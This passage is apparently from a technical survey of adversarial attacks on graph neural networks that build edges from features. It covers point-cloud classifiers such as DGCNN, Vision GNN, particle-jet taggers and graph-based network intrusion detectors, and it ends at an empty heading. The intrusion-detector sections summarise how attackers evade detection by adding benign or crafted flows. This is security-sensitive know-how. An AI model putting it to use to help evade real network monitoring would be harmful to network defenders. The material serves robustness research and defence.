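$$\frac{d\hat y}{dX}=\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial X}-\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial\psi}\left(\frac{\partial^2C}{\partial\psi^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2C}{\partial\psi\,\partial X}.$$

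The first term is the gradient for a builder with fixed parameters, as in the framework of Liu and colleagues. The second accounts for how the poisoned data changes the parameters the builder learns. The gradient has the same two terms for a graph neural network that learns its edges during training, except that $\psi$ also includes the network's weights and the features enter the messages directly. If the builder uses hard kNN, the attacker also needs a soft substitute for it during training.

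Experiments that poison a supplied graph do not test how poisoned features change the edges built from them. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) allows arbitrary changes to edges and features but defines them as separate manipulations. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) studies wrong labels on a graph with a given adjacency matrix, much as Franci and colleagues do for label propagation. The survey *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (2024) describes poisoning attacks that flip edges or add nodes.

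*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) focuses on edge poisoning because earlier work found it more effective than feature poisoning. That may not hold for a similarity graph, where poisoned features also change the edges. A fair comparison would require training the network on the poisoned features twice, once with the original edges and once with rebuilt ones. If the graph builder is learned, a third run with edges rebuilt using the builder's original parameters would separate the edge changes caused directly by the poisoned features from those caused by training the builder on them.

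## Attacks on networks that rebuild the graph at every layer

When a network rebuilds its graph at every layer, a change to the input passes through several graph builders in a row, whereas label propagation builds its graph only once, from the input features. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known network with layer-wise rebuilding, DGCNN, to classify three-dimensional shapes. Two early studies found DGCNN harder to attack than networks that don't rebuild their graphs, and both suggested that its changing graphs were partly why. It is still unclear whether those graphs protect the network or only make the attacker's gradient misleading.

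### DGCNN layer by layer

The usual input is a cloud of 1,024 points with three coordinates each, scaled to fit a sphere of radius 1. DGCNN first gives each point a list of its 20 nearest points, counting the point itself. It then applies an operation called EdgeConv, which computes a value for every edge from the point's own features $x_i$ and the difference $x_j-x_i$. For output channel $m$,

$$e_{ijm}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\theta_m\cdot(x_j-x_i)+\phi_m\cdot x_i\big),\qquad x'_{im}=\max_{j\in N(i)}e_{ijm},$$

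where $\theta_m$ and $\phi_m$ are learned weights. The difference describes the shape of the surface around the point, and $x_i$ records where on the object the point lies. A GCN averages over neighbours, but EdgeConv keeps only the largest value in each channel. The first layer has 64 channels, so each point leaves it with 64 features in place of three coordinates.

The second layer discards the old lists and finds each point's 20 nearest points again, this time by the distance between their 64-feature vectors. EdgeConv runs on the new graph, and the third and fourth layers repeat the procedure. The network then joins the outputs of all four layers, pools them over the whole cloud and predicts a class.

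Wang and colleagues tested DGCNN on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories. DGCNN classified 92.9% of the test shapes correctly. A version that built one graph from the coordinates and used it in every layer reached 92.2%, so rebuilding the graph raised accuracy on clean data by 0.7 percentage points.

### Rewiring points that did not move

An example with four points on a line shows how an attack spreads from one graph to the next. Points $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ lie at 1.00, 1.30, 2.00 and 2.30, and each point's neighbour list contains the point itself and the nearest other point. With $\theta=2$ and $\phi=1$, EdgeConv returns $x_i+2(x_j-x_i)$ for point $i$ if the other point, $j$, lies to its right, and $x_i$ otherwise. The attacker moves $b$ to 1.45.

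| Point | Coordinate | Neighbour in first graph | Feature after layer 1 | Neighbour in second graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.00 | $b$ | 1.60 → 1.90 | $b$ → $d$ |
| $b$ | 1.30 → 1.45 | $a$ | 1.30 → 1.45 | $a$ |
| $c$ | 2.00 | $d$ | 2.60 | $d$ |
| $d$ | 2.30 | $c$ | 2.30 | $c$ |

The first graph stays the same, but the feature of $a$ rises because its neighbour has moved, which brings $a$ closer to $d$ than to $b$. The second graph now links $a$ to $d$, although neither point moved in the input.

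In a real cloud the effect can reach much further. Each point is on 20 neighbour lists on average, so moving one point can alter the first-layer features of about 20 points. Each of those is on about 20 lists in the second graph, so the change can reach up to 400 of the 1,024 points, or fewer where the lists overlap. By the third layer it can affect the whole cloud. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) describes a defence that targets this spread with a module that makes DGCNN's internal features for clean and noisy shapes more alike.

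Because the layer takes a maximum over neighbours, a point that leaves a list matters only if it supplied the largest value in some channel. For a fixed point $i$, the largest value of $\theta_m\cdot x_j$ comes from the neighbour that lies farthest in the direction of $\theta_m$. The neighbour about to leave a list is the one farthest from $i$, so it always lies farthest in some direction. If a channel's weights point roughly that way, the feature jumps when the neighbour leaves.

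A jump can also reverse the gradient. Suppose a second layer applies the same formula to the second graph in the example. As $b$ increases from 1.30 to 1.433, the output for $a$ rises from 1.60 to 1.87, at a rate of 2. When $b$ passes 1.433, $a$ switches its neighbour to $d$ and its output jumps to 2.73. The output then falls at a rate of 2 as $b$ increases further, so for an attacker who wants to raise it, the gradient now points toward lower $b$.

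### The first comparisons

Early attack studies compared DGCNN with two related networks, PointNet and PointNet++. PointNet processes each point separately and then takes the maximum of each feature over the whole cloud, so it has no edges. PointNet++ groups points that are close together in the input coordinates.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, moved all the points of a shape in small steps along the gradient to lower the score of the correct class. They limited the average distance from an attacked point to the nearest original point. PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 fell from 89.2% without an attack to 59.2% at a limit of 0.02, 39.4% at 0.03 and zero at 0.06. PointNet++ was less robust than PointNet, and DGCNN was more robust than either. They attributed DGCNN's robustness partly to "shattered gradients", because its changing edges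 disturb the gradient on the way back to the input.

*AdvPC*, by Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019), instead capped the change to each coordinate. Its attack has to fool the classifier with both the altered cloud and a copy cleaned up by an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary shapes. This makes the attack depend less on the particular network and more on the data, so it works better against other networks. Hamdi and colleagues compared it with two earlier attacks, 3D-Adv and KNN Attack, on 250 shapes with caps from 0.01 to 0.75. DGCNN generally kept the highest accuracy under all three attacks. Without an attack, its accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 92.8% for PointNet and 91.5% for both versions of PointNet++.

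DGCNN's advantage lies mainly at small attack budgets. When each coordinate could change by up to 0.18, 3D-Adv fooled it on every shape, KNN Attack on 99.6% of them and AdvPC on 94.8%. That cap is large relative to the distances between neighbouring points. If 1,024 points lie evenly on a sphere of radius 1, the 20 nearest to any point are within 0.28 of it, while a change of 0.18 in all three coordinates moves a point by 0.31. The attacker could therefore replace most of a point's neighbours in the first graph.

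The next table gives AdvPC's success rates at this cap when the attacker computes the altered shape on one network and then uses it against another. The table includes multi-scale (MSG) and single-scale (SSG) versions of PointNet++.

| Attack computed on | PointNet | PointNet++ (MSG) | PointNet++ (SSG) | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 98.8% | 20.4% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| PointNet++ (MSG) | 13.2% | 97.2% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
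| PointNet++ (SSG) | 12.0% | 27.2% | 99.2% | 22.8% |
| DGCNN | 19.6% | 46.0% | 64.4% | 94.8% |

### Do changing neighbourhoods explain the result?

Hamdi and colleagues suggest that DGCNN resists attack because its neighbourhoods change from layer to layer and from one step of the attack to the next. This could make the gradient change direction sharply between steps, so that the attack fails. The four-point example shows that the gradient can reverse, but a reversal need not stop an attack. An attacker who keeps the best result found so far still has the output of 2.73, even if later steps go back and forth across the jump. The attacks in the AdvPC experiments kept their best result and ran from two different starting points.

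PointNet++ is another reason to doubt that graph changes between attack steps alone explain DGCNN's robustness. Zhang and colleagues point out that it builds its graph from the attacked coordinates, so its neighbourhoods also change during an attack. Yet they found it less robust than PointNet, which has no neighbourhoods. If rewiring does protect DGCNN, the protection must come from the later graphs, which it builds from internal features.

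Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't show that DGCNN is robust. Shattered gradients are a form of gradient masking, so adversarial shapes may still exist close to the original. Zhang and colleagues warn in their discussion of defences that shattered gradients "give a false sense of security", yet they count the same effect as a contribution to DGCNN's robustness.

The comparison with PointNet also doesn't isolate the effect of rebuilding the graph, because the networks differ in other ways. PointNet's output depends on a limited set of critical points, those that supply the maximum for at least one feature, so an attacker can concentrate on them. DGCNN has different layers, more accurate predictions and features that combine information from many points, any of which could make it harder to attack whether or not it rebuilds the graph.

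To separate real robustness from masking, an evaluation needs attacks that don't depend on DGCNN's ordinary gradient. These attacks can be transferred from another network, built from queries to the model, or computed with gradients through soft neighbour choices, as already described for other graph builders. If one of them succeeds with a smaller change than the ordinary gradient attack needs, the ordinary attack has overstated the network's robustness. Testing a version of DGCNN with frozen neighbours would show how much of the effect comes from rewiring.

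### Attacks borrowed from other networks

The results of transferred attacks conflict. Zhang and colleagues computed attacks on PointNet and tested them on DGCNN at a limit of 0.03. With the plain gradient, DGCNN's accuracy on the shapes tested fell only from 88.6% to 87.0%. With momentum, which adds the gradients of earlier steps to the current one, it fell from 90.1% to 4.8%. Momentum attacks computed on PointNet++ reduced it to 2.8%.

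These percentages probably don't refer to the whole test set. For the network on which they computed the attack, Zhang and colleagues always report 100% accuracy before the attack and 0% after it, so they seem to have counted only shapes that fooled that network. At the same limit, the plain attack fooled PointNet on about half the test set. If the momentum attack did equally well, DGCNN's accuracy on the full set would be at most about 53%, which is still a severe loss from an attack that never used DGCNN's gradient.

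AdvPC's transfers were much weaker. The best attack from another network fooled DGCNN on 39.6% of shapes, and 3D-Adv, when computed on PointNet, fooled it on only 6.8%, which is hardly above DGCNN's normal error rate. The difference may come from the budget. Zhang and colleagues measure how far an attacked point is from the nearest original point, which may not be where it started. A point can therefore move to another original position without adding to the measured distance. All 1,024 points could even gather at one original position for a total distance of zero. Momentum makes long moves more likely, and this budget may not count them. The cap used for AdvPC does limit how far each point moves.

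The AdvPC table doesn't show the usual sign of masking, because at a cap of 0.18 the direct attack on DGCNN succeeds far more often than any transferred one. It also gives little support to the idea that rebuilding the graph blocks transferred attacks. Averaged over the three other source networks, AdvPC fooled DGCNN on 28% of shapes and PointNet, which has no edges, on only 15%, the lowest rate of the four networks.

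The matter is less clear at smaller caps, where DGCNN had its advantage. A useful comparison would test the best borrowed attack and the best direct attack on the same shapes, with the same small cap on each coordinate. The momentum tables can't be used for this because they leave out the shapes on which the direct attack failed.

### Attacks that see only the predicted label

An attacker who can only query the network doesn't use its gradient, so shattered gradients can't directly mislead the attacker. *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker sees only the predicted class. Its attack first blends the original shape with one from the target class. Averaging the coordinates of two unordered clouds would scramble the surface, so the attack blends them in the spectral domain, which represents each cloud as a sum of coarse and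 fine patterns over a kNN graph.

The blend lies close to the boundary between the two classes. The attack then moves along this boundary towards the original shape, using queries to estimate the boundary's direction. Round $t$ uses $30\sqrt t$ queries for this estimate, which comes to about 20,000 over 100 rounds.

Liu and colleagues compared how much each attack had to change 250 correctly classified shapes from ModelNet40 to reach a 100% success rate. The next table gives the Euclidean size of the change to the whole point cloud. PGD is a standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps. 3D-Adv needed the smallest change of the ten gradient attacks compared.

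| Network | Label-only attack | PGD | 3D-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.811 | 0.738 | 0.551 |
| PointNet++ | 0.887 | 0.760 | 0.570 |
| DGCNN | 0.757 | 0.776 | 0.577 |

An attacker with gradients has far more information than one who sees only labels, and so should need a smaller change. PGD needed a smaller change than the label-only attack on five of the six networks in the study, including PointNet and PointNet++, but not on DGCNN. This would be expected if DGCNN's gradients were less useful than those of the other networks.

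This is a weak sign, however, because the difference is only about 2% and PGD searches for a wrong prediction within a budget, not for the smallest change that causes one. 3D-Adv also follows DGCNN's gradient, and it needed 24% less change than the label-only attack, so the gradient does lead to adversarial shapes that the label-only attack misses. Under 3D-Adv, DGCNN required only 5% more change than PointNet.

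### Freezing the neighbours

The single-graph version of DGCNN is the closest the original paper comes to a frozen-neighbour control, but Wang and colleagues report only its accuracy without an attack. They also removed points at random and found that DGCNN still worked reasonably well with half of them gone. Random removal is a weak test of robustness to an attacker, who would choose the points that matter most.

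The single-graph version would also be an imperfect control. Its edges can still change because it builds its graph from the attacked coordinates, and its weights differ because it is trained separately. A stricter test uses the trained DGCNN, but stores the 20 neighbours that each point has in every layer for the clean shape and reuses them when the network processes the attacked shape. This version has the same weights and clean-shape predictions as the normal DGCNN, so any difference between the two under attack comes from rewiring.

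In the four-point example, suppose the attack succeeds when the second-layer output for $a$ exceeds 2.5. If the lists are frozen, $b$ must move by more than 0.45, but a move of just over 0.133 is enough if they are rebuilt. Rebuilding therefore makes the network easier to attack in this example, and the ordinary gradient happens to lead towards the jump.

If the real DGCNN instead needed larger changes than its frozen copy, there would be two possible reasons. The new edges may provide real protection by cancelling the effect of the changed features, for example when the graph builder removes an edge that would have carried a message. Or there may be successful shapes beyond the jumps where edges change, which the ordinary gradient doesn't find because of gradient masking. Running soft-neighbour and query attacks on both networks would help tell these cases apart.

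A soft version of EdgeConv is easy to write down. With the ReLU in the formula above, every edge value is zero or positive, so one can multiply it by a soft weight $A_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 and take the maximum over all points:

$$x'_{im}=\max_j A_{ij}\,e_{ijm}.$$

When all weights are 0 or 1, this is the original operation. DGCNN's classifier uses a leaky ReLU, which lets reduced negative values through, so the formula would need a small correction. The computation and memory required are greater because each point now has 1,024 possible neighbours instead of 20. In the last layer, with 256 channels, the edge values for a single shape take about a gigabyte at four bytes each, which is still feasible for a few hundred test shapes. The gradient attacks of Zhang, Hamdi and their colleagues treat the neighbours as constants, so they don't test this possibility.

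### Success rates and the size of the change

Recent attacks fool DGCNN on nearly every shape, so the success rate alone no longer distinguishes it from other networks. The size of the change that an attack needs is more informative. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SubAttack, which needs smaller changes. It moves points with large gradients further than others and adjusts the step size to each shape. It also divides the points at random into four subsets. At each step it tries moving all 15 combinations of subsets and chooses the one with the best balance of damage and distortion.

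Chen and colleagues tested attacks on four networks, with the change to each coordinate capped at 0.16. PCT is based on attention, and CurveNet, a more recent design, uses the geometry of the shape. ScanObjectNN contains scans of real indoor objects, with missing parts and background clutter. The table gives the Euclidean size of the change, and the success rate was at least 99.5% for every entry.

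| Dataset | Network | 3D-Adv | SubAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | PointNet | 0.768 | 0.163 |
| | DGCNN | 1.388 | 0.296 |
| | PCT | 1.366 | 0.275 |
| | CurveNet | 1.278 | 0.261 |
| ScanObjectNN | PointNet | 0.735 | 0.215 |
| | DGCNN | 1.127 | 0.137 |
| | PCT | 1.244 | 0.212 |
| | CurveNet | 1.536 | 0.286 |

On ModelNet40, fooling DGCNN takes a change 1.8 times as large as fooling PointNet. SubAttack reduced the change needed by a factor of 4.7 for both networks, so the ratio is the same as under the older attack. A better attack would probably have shrunk DGCNN's advantage if that advantage came only from weak attacks. The unchanged ratio is therefore evidence against gradient masking, though not decisive, because both attacks follow the ordinary gradient and could miss the same adversarial shapes. PCT and CurveNet need almost as large a change as DGCNN, so PointNet looks unusually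 easy to attack on this dataset, and DGCNN does not stand out much from the rest.

The order is different on the real scans. DGCNN required 1.5 times as much change as PointNet under 3D-Adv, but only 0.64 times as much under SubAttack, where it required the least change of the four networks. An evaluation using only 3D-Adv would have ranked DGCNN as more robust than PointNet. DGCNN rebuilds its graph on both datasets, so rebuilding doesn't guarantee an advantage.

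How SubAttack chooses its steps may matter here. It runs the network on every candidate, and each run rebuilds all the graphs, so the choice reflects rewiring even though the gradient does not. Compared with the same attack without subsets, it reduced the size of the change for DGCNN by 11% on ModelNet40 and 22% on ScanObjectNN, and for PointNet by 10% and 4%. In a separate experiment on DGCNN, raising the number of subsets from one to eight lowered the size of the change from 0.332 to 0.237, while the time per shape rose from 0.24 to 13.79 seconds. Part of this gain probably comes from moving fewer points, which the attack's scoring rule rewards, rather than from handling the jumps better.

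Small changes of this kind cause little rewiring in the first graph. A total of 0.296 over 1,024 points is a typical movement of 0.009 per point, in a cloud scaled to fit a unit cube. If the points were spread evenly over a sphere that just fits in the cube, random movements of that size would replace about one of each point's 20 neighbours. This is only a rough guide, because an attack's movements are deliberate and the later graphs may change more. But it suggests that the message effect could account for much of the damage, which the frozen copy would reveal.

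How visible a change is depends on more than its Euclidean size. The Chamfer distance averages the squared distance from each altered point to the nearest original point, while the Hausdorff distance takes the largest such distance and so is sensitive to stray points. On ModelNet40, SubAttack's changes for DGCNN have a Chamfer distance 3.6 times that for PointNet but a smaller Hausdorff distance, so they affect the surface more overall but leave fewer conspicuous outliers. Liu and colleagues' label-only attack needs a smaller Euclidean change for DGCNN than for PointNet, but the Chamfer distance is more than twice as large for DGCNN and the Hausdorff distance is almost the same. Whether DGCNN or PointNet counts as more robust therefore depends on the measure, the dataset and the attack.

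Perturbation sizes from different papers also aren't comparable. For the 3D-Adv attack on DGCNN, Liu and colleagues report 0.577 and Chen and colleagues report 1.388. Liu and colleagues scale their shapes to a ball and make the network predict a chosen wrong class, while Chen and colleagues scale theirs to a cube and accept any wrong class.

### Image patches as nodes

Vision GNN applies layer-wise rebuilding to images. Chaidos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), who analyse the model in *Explaining Vision GNNs*, describe how it cuts a picture into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a feature vector. It then adds a learned vector that encodes the square's position in the picture. At every layer, the model links each square to those whose features have the highest cosine similarity to its own. It updates the features with

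$$x_i'=\big[x_i,\ \max_{j\in N(i)}(x_j-x_i)\big]\,W,$$

taking the maximum separately for each feature. Like EdgeConv, this combines a node's own features with its differences from its neighbours. After the last layer, the model averages over all the squares and predicts a class.

An attacker could change background pixels until a square resembles part of the main object. Squares on the object might then link to it, and its features could supply some of their maxima. The position vector limits this somewhat, because the pixels control only part of each square's initial features. Scaling a square's whole feature vector would leave its edges unchanged, but scaling only the pixel features doesn't leave them exactly the same, because the position vector isn't scaled with them.

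Chaidos and colleagues examined how the links change from layer to layer. In a picture of several dogs, a square on one dog's face is linked to nearby parts of the same dog in the second layer, and to the faces of other dogs in the third. They measured how similar linked squares are in features and appearance, and how far apart they lie. They used 10,000 ordinary images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and "adversarial" images from ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that image classifiers often get wrong. They conclude that the graphs help to explain the model's decisions, but that its reasoning doesn't necessarily match human perception, especially in deeper layers.

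The photographs in ImageNet-A are naturally difficult rather than altered to fool a model, and they have no easy versions whose graphs could be compared with theirs. The study can therefore show how the graphs of difficult and ordinary photographs differ on average, but not how many links a small change in pixels can replace. Measuring that would require attacking individual images, counting the replaced links at each layer, and running the network again with the original links held in place.

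### Particle jets

Physicists use similar networks as jet taggers, which predict what kind of particle produced a jet (a narrow spray of particles from a high-energy collision). *ParticleNet* (2019) treats a jet as an unordered cloud of particles and applies EdgeConv to it. It reached 94.0% accuracy on a benchmark for recognising jets from top quarks. *Performance studies of jet flavor tagging and measurement of $R_b(R_c)$ using ParticleNet* (2022) describes the model as a customised DGCNN that updates its graph dynamically. A small error in a particle's measured energy or direction could therefore change which particles exchange information in later layers.

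Measurement error also provides a natural attack budget. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) searched for changes that stay within each feature's experimental uncertainty. Their attack follows the gradient and penalizes changes that would visibly distort a feature's distribution or shift it in one direction. They tested it on three models, using simulated collisions. One was a graph neural network that uses the tracks of individual particles to distinguish jets started by quarks from jets started by gluons.

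About 2% to 3% of predictions changed in all three tests. Classifiers trained to tell the altered events from the originals did no better than guessing. Training on altered examples reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

One of the other two models is a fully connected network with 12 input features and no graph, and its predictions changed at a similar rate to the jet tagger's. The result is therefore not evidence of an edge effect, whatever rule the jet tagger uses to link tracks.

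## Attacks on intrusion detectors that link traffic records by shared attributes

A network intrusion detector monitors a computer network and raises an alarm when traffic looks malicious. Detectors based on graph neural networks usually work with flows, which are records that each summarise one communication by its source, destination, duration, packet count, byte count and similar measurements. They build edges by comparing addresses instead of distances, so the edges depend on which machines communicated with each other.

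### From flow records to edges

Let flow $i$ have source $s_i$, destination $d_i$ and measurements $x_i$. In a flow graph, hosts are nodes, and each flow is an edge from $s_i$ to $d_i$ with $x_i$ as its features. The detector in *Self-Supervised Learning of Graph Representations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses a flow graph, as does *E-GraphSAGE* (2021), which classifies each edge as benign or malicious and has become a common target in attack studies.

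Most graph neural networks classify nodes, so some detectors use a line graph instead. Each flow becomes a node with features $x_i$, and an edge joins two flows that share an endpoint:

$$A_{ij}=1\ \text{ if }\ \{s_i,d_i\}\cap\{s_j,d_j\}\neq\varnothing,\qquad A_{ij}=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

This graph builder has no edge margin. Two addresses are either equal or different, so no small change brings a pair closer to being linked. The number of edges also grows quickly. If one host takes part in 200 flows, those flows all link to one another and produce 19,900 edges.

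Variants of this rule link different flows. Suppose host $c$ contacts $u$ and $v$, and $u$ then contacts $w$. The formula above links the flow $c\to u$ to both $c\to v$ and $u\to w$. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (Friji, Olivereau and Sarkiss, 2023) describes a directed line graph in which two flows are adjacent only if one ends where the other begins, so $c\to u$ links only to $u\to w$. The paper instead proposes joining flows with the same source or the same destination, which links $c\to u$ only to $c\to v$.

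In all three versions, the source and destination determine the edges, while packet sizes and timings only describe a flow. An attribute that only describes a flow in one detector can affect the edges in another. Friji and colleagues weight each edge by the cosine similarity of the two flows' measurements, so a change in packet size can strengthen or weaken an edge, though it can't create one. Some detectors treat every pair of address and port number as a separate node, so the port helps determine which nodes an edge connects. Others divide the traffic into time windows and merge all events between two hosts in a window into one edge, so a delay can move an edge to another window.

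Friji and colleagues also claim that their graph is immune to IP spoofing, the use of false source addresses. In their example, the disguised flows go to the same victim as the earlier ones, so the shared destination still links them. A flow with a false source and a new destination would have no such link.

### Changing packet size and timing

*Unveiling the potential of Graph Neural Networks for robust Intrusion Detection* (Pujol-Perich, Suárez-Varela and colleagues, 2021) reports an early robustness test that changed only descriptive attributes. The detector uses a graph with a node for every host and every flow, and links each flow to its source and destination hosts. It reached a weighted F1-score of 0.99 on CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of normal traffic mixed with attacks. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of malicious flows that the detector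 finds.

They then raised the packet size of malicious flows by up to 200 bytes and, in a separate test, the time between packets by up to two seconds. The graph detector kept its accuracy, while the F1-scores of other machine-learning models fell by up to 50%. Two of the four comparison models had scored at or near zero on most attack types even before these changes, so the meaningful comparison is with the random forest and the decision tree, which had matched the graph detector on unaltered traffic.

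The experiment by Pujol-Perich and colleagues doesn't test rewiring, because the edges depend only on addresses, which stayed the same. Rebuilding the graph therefore reproduces the original, so the edge effect is zero and a frozen-graph attack is the same as a rebuilt-graph attack. They attribute the result to structural patterns that "remain unchanged". They increased one kind of measurement at a time by fixed amounts and did not choose the changes to fool the model.

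The dataset may also have favoured the graph detector. Friji and colleagues found that the firewall in CIC-IDS2017 had replaced the addresses of four external attackers with a single address, which accounts for over 99% of the malicious flows they list. Almost all attacks therefore share one host node. A detector could learn this pattern, and changing packet sizes would not remove it.

In *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024) later tested larger changes, again without altering the edges. They increased combinations of duration, incoming bytes, outgoing bytes and packet count by amounts from 1 to 1,024. On botnet traffic, the average recall of a random forest fell to about 0.1, while that of two graph detectors fell only slightly.

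Graph detectors resist fixed increases in features much better than changes optimised against the model. Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi (2025), in *REAL-IoT*, used the gradient attack PGD with full access to three graph detectors. With the largest feature changes allowed, recall fell from 0.74 to 0.54 for CAGN-GAT, which weights neighbours by attention. The accuracy of E-GraphSAGE fell from 0.90 to 0.73, although its recall rose from 0.83 to 0.91, so the harm came from false alarms. These attacks also left the edges unchanged. Zhan and colleagues doubt that an outside attacker would have the access that PGD needs.

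### Adding traffic

Venturi and colleagues study an attacker who already controls at least one machine in the network and knows the addresses of some others. The attacker assumes that a graph detector is present but doesn't know its parameters or its full list of features, and can't access the software that turns packets into flows and flows into a graph. The attacker therefore can't delete a recorded flow, but can send new traffic, which produces new flows and adds the corresponding edges to the graph.

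Venturi and colleagues tested adding three kinds of flow: benign flows from compromised nodes to random destinations, malicious flows to random destinations, and benign flows to endpoints not yet in the graph. They left out attacks with false source addresses because many networks block them. The data covered five botnets from CTU-13 and eight attack types from ToN-IoT, a dataset that contains traffic from internet-connected devices. For each botnet or attack type, they trained one detector with E-GraphSAGE on flow graphs and another with LineGraphSAGE on line graphs.

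| Added traffic | E-GraphSAGE | LineGraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mean recall 0.934 (CTU-13) and 0.971 (ToN-IoT) | Mean recall 0.916 (CTU-13) and 0.980 (ToN-IoT) |
| Benign flows to existing nodes | Inadequate recall on botnets after one flow per compromised node | Recall below 0.5 on most botnets with more than 5 flows per node |
| Malicious flows to existing nodes | Recall near zero in most cases at the largest numbers | Smaller losses, but recall still inadequate |
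| Benign flows to new nodes | No visible loss with one new node; recall near zero in almost all cases with 1,000 nodes and 20 flows to each | Large losses in only a few cases |

For several attack types, adding malicious flows lowered recall at first but then raised it again, probably because the extra traffic formed a pattern that the detector recognised.

Much of the damage to E-GraphSAGE comes from benign flows diluting the features of malicious ones. The model averages the features of the flows at each endpoint and represents a flow by the vectors of its two endpoints, so a flow's own features count only as part of these averages. If an endpoint's only flow is malicious, adding one benign flow halves the malicious flow's share of the average, and adding 20 reduces it to about 5%. LineGraphSAGE uses a line graph, in which each flow is a node, and GraphSAGE processes a node's own features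 separately from the average over its neighbours. This separation is a likely reason LineGraphSAGE held up better.

The claim that one added flow per node is enough can still mean adding thousands of flows per machine, because a node is a pair of address and port, and computers normally use a new port for each outgoing connection. In the test set for the Neris botnet, which has 20,284 malicious flows, one flow per compromised node adds 13,755 flows, and 20 per node adds 275,100. If each node were a whole machine and ten machines had sent all the malicious flows, each would have sent about 2,000, and adding one benign flow to each would hardly change the average.

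Adding benign flows had no visible effect on the detectors of denial-of-service (DoS) attacks, which overload a service with requests. The number of malicious flows per node explains this better than the small number of compromised nodes in the test set, which Venturi and colleagues suggest limited the attacker. The DoS test set has 202 compromised nodes and the Menti botnet test set has 201, yet the botnet detectors were the most vulnerable. Malicious flows average 23 per node for the DoS attacks and 1 for Menti. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because twenty added flows would make up almost half of an average DoS node's traffic, and detection still did not visibly drop.

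Attacks can also do harm by causing false alarms, which recall doesn't measure. When Zhan and colleagues added 20% more nodes, the recall of E-GraphSAGE stayed at about 0.83, but its precision fell from 0.94 to 0.80 and its accuracy from 0.90 to 0.73. Removing up to 30% of the edges had almost no effect, so being unable to delete records may not limit an attacker much. Venturi and colleagues point out that too many false alarms can make a detector useless, but they measure only recall under attack.

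### Attackers who can choose the edges

An attacker with full knowledge of the detector can choose which connections to add. *Are We There Yet?* (2025) reports such attacks on three detectors that use time windows. An attack counts as successful only if the detector classifies both the malicious event and the traffic added to cover it as normal. These are the success rates against one of the detectors, VGRNN:

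| Added edges | LANL (Los Alamos laboratory) | OpTC (about 1,000 machines) | Enterprise network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

The low rates on the enterprise network don't mean that VGRNN is a good detector. In one simulated intrusion there, it flagged 24% of normal edges as malicious. According to *Are We There Yet?*, the additions that would have best hidden an attack set off alarms themselves, so a detector can look robust because it raises too many false alarms.

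These detectors merge repeated contacts, so another connection between two hosts already linked in the same window adds no edge. To add one, the attacker has to connect a new pair of hosts or use another window.

### Adding a flow and altering one

Adding a flow adds a row to the feature matrix and, in a line graph, many edges. If a compromised host has 50 flows and a server has 200 others, a new flow between them links to all 250. The host's flows are then two steps from the server's, so a graph neural network with two rounds of message passing exchanges information between them.

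Adding a flow creates edges only to that flow and removes none, whereas adding a node to a kNN graph can displace existing edges. An attacker therefore can't remove any of the original edges by adding flows, although the old neighbours count for less in each average.

Changing an existing flow's source or destination could remove edges as well as create them, much as moving a point does in a threshold graph. But the attacker has less freedom to change existing flows than to add new ones. A malicious flow's destination is usually the victim, and its source has to be a machine the attacker controls if the attack depends on replies. Added flows only have to change the graph, so the attacker can send them almost anywhere.

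### Training on flows with new endpoints

In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025) trained E-GraphSAGE to withstand added flows. They used a form of adversarial training, which teaches a model with altered examples. After 100 rounds of ordinary training, they continued for another 100 rounds with extra flows in the training data. Each extra flow kept the measurements of a benign flow, but both endpoints were replaced by nodes with very few connections. They increased the number of these copies in stages.

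The attacker has compromised one host, but the defender doesn't know which one. The attacker can't see the detector's predictions. The tests again used the CTU-13 and ToN-IoT datasets.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Mean F1 without attack, CTU-13 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Mean F1 without attack, ToN-IoT | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| Menti recall without attack | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Menti mean recall with added benign flows | 0.027 | 0.926 |

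The last row appears to average over attacks that add 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 flows per compromised node. If so, adding one flow per node was enough to cut the ordinary detector's recall to 0.135 or less.

Hardening worked best for the Menti botnet. Galli and colleagues also report clear gains for several other botnets and attack types, but no hardened detector was perfect. The training examples closely resemble the most damaging attack in the test, and the evaluation doesn't include an adaptive attack designed around the new training. It also doesn't measure false alarms under attack, where the results of Zhan and colleagues suggest a detector may fail. On unaltered Virut botnet traffic, hardening lowered precision from 0.979 to 0.947, so the share of alarms that were false rose from about 2% to 5%.

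### What real traffic allows

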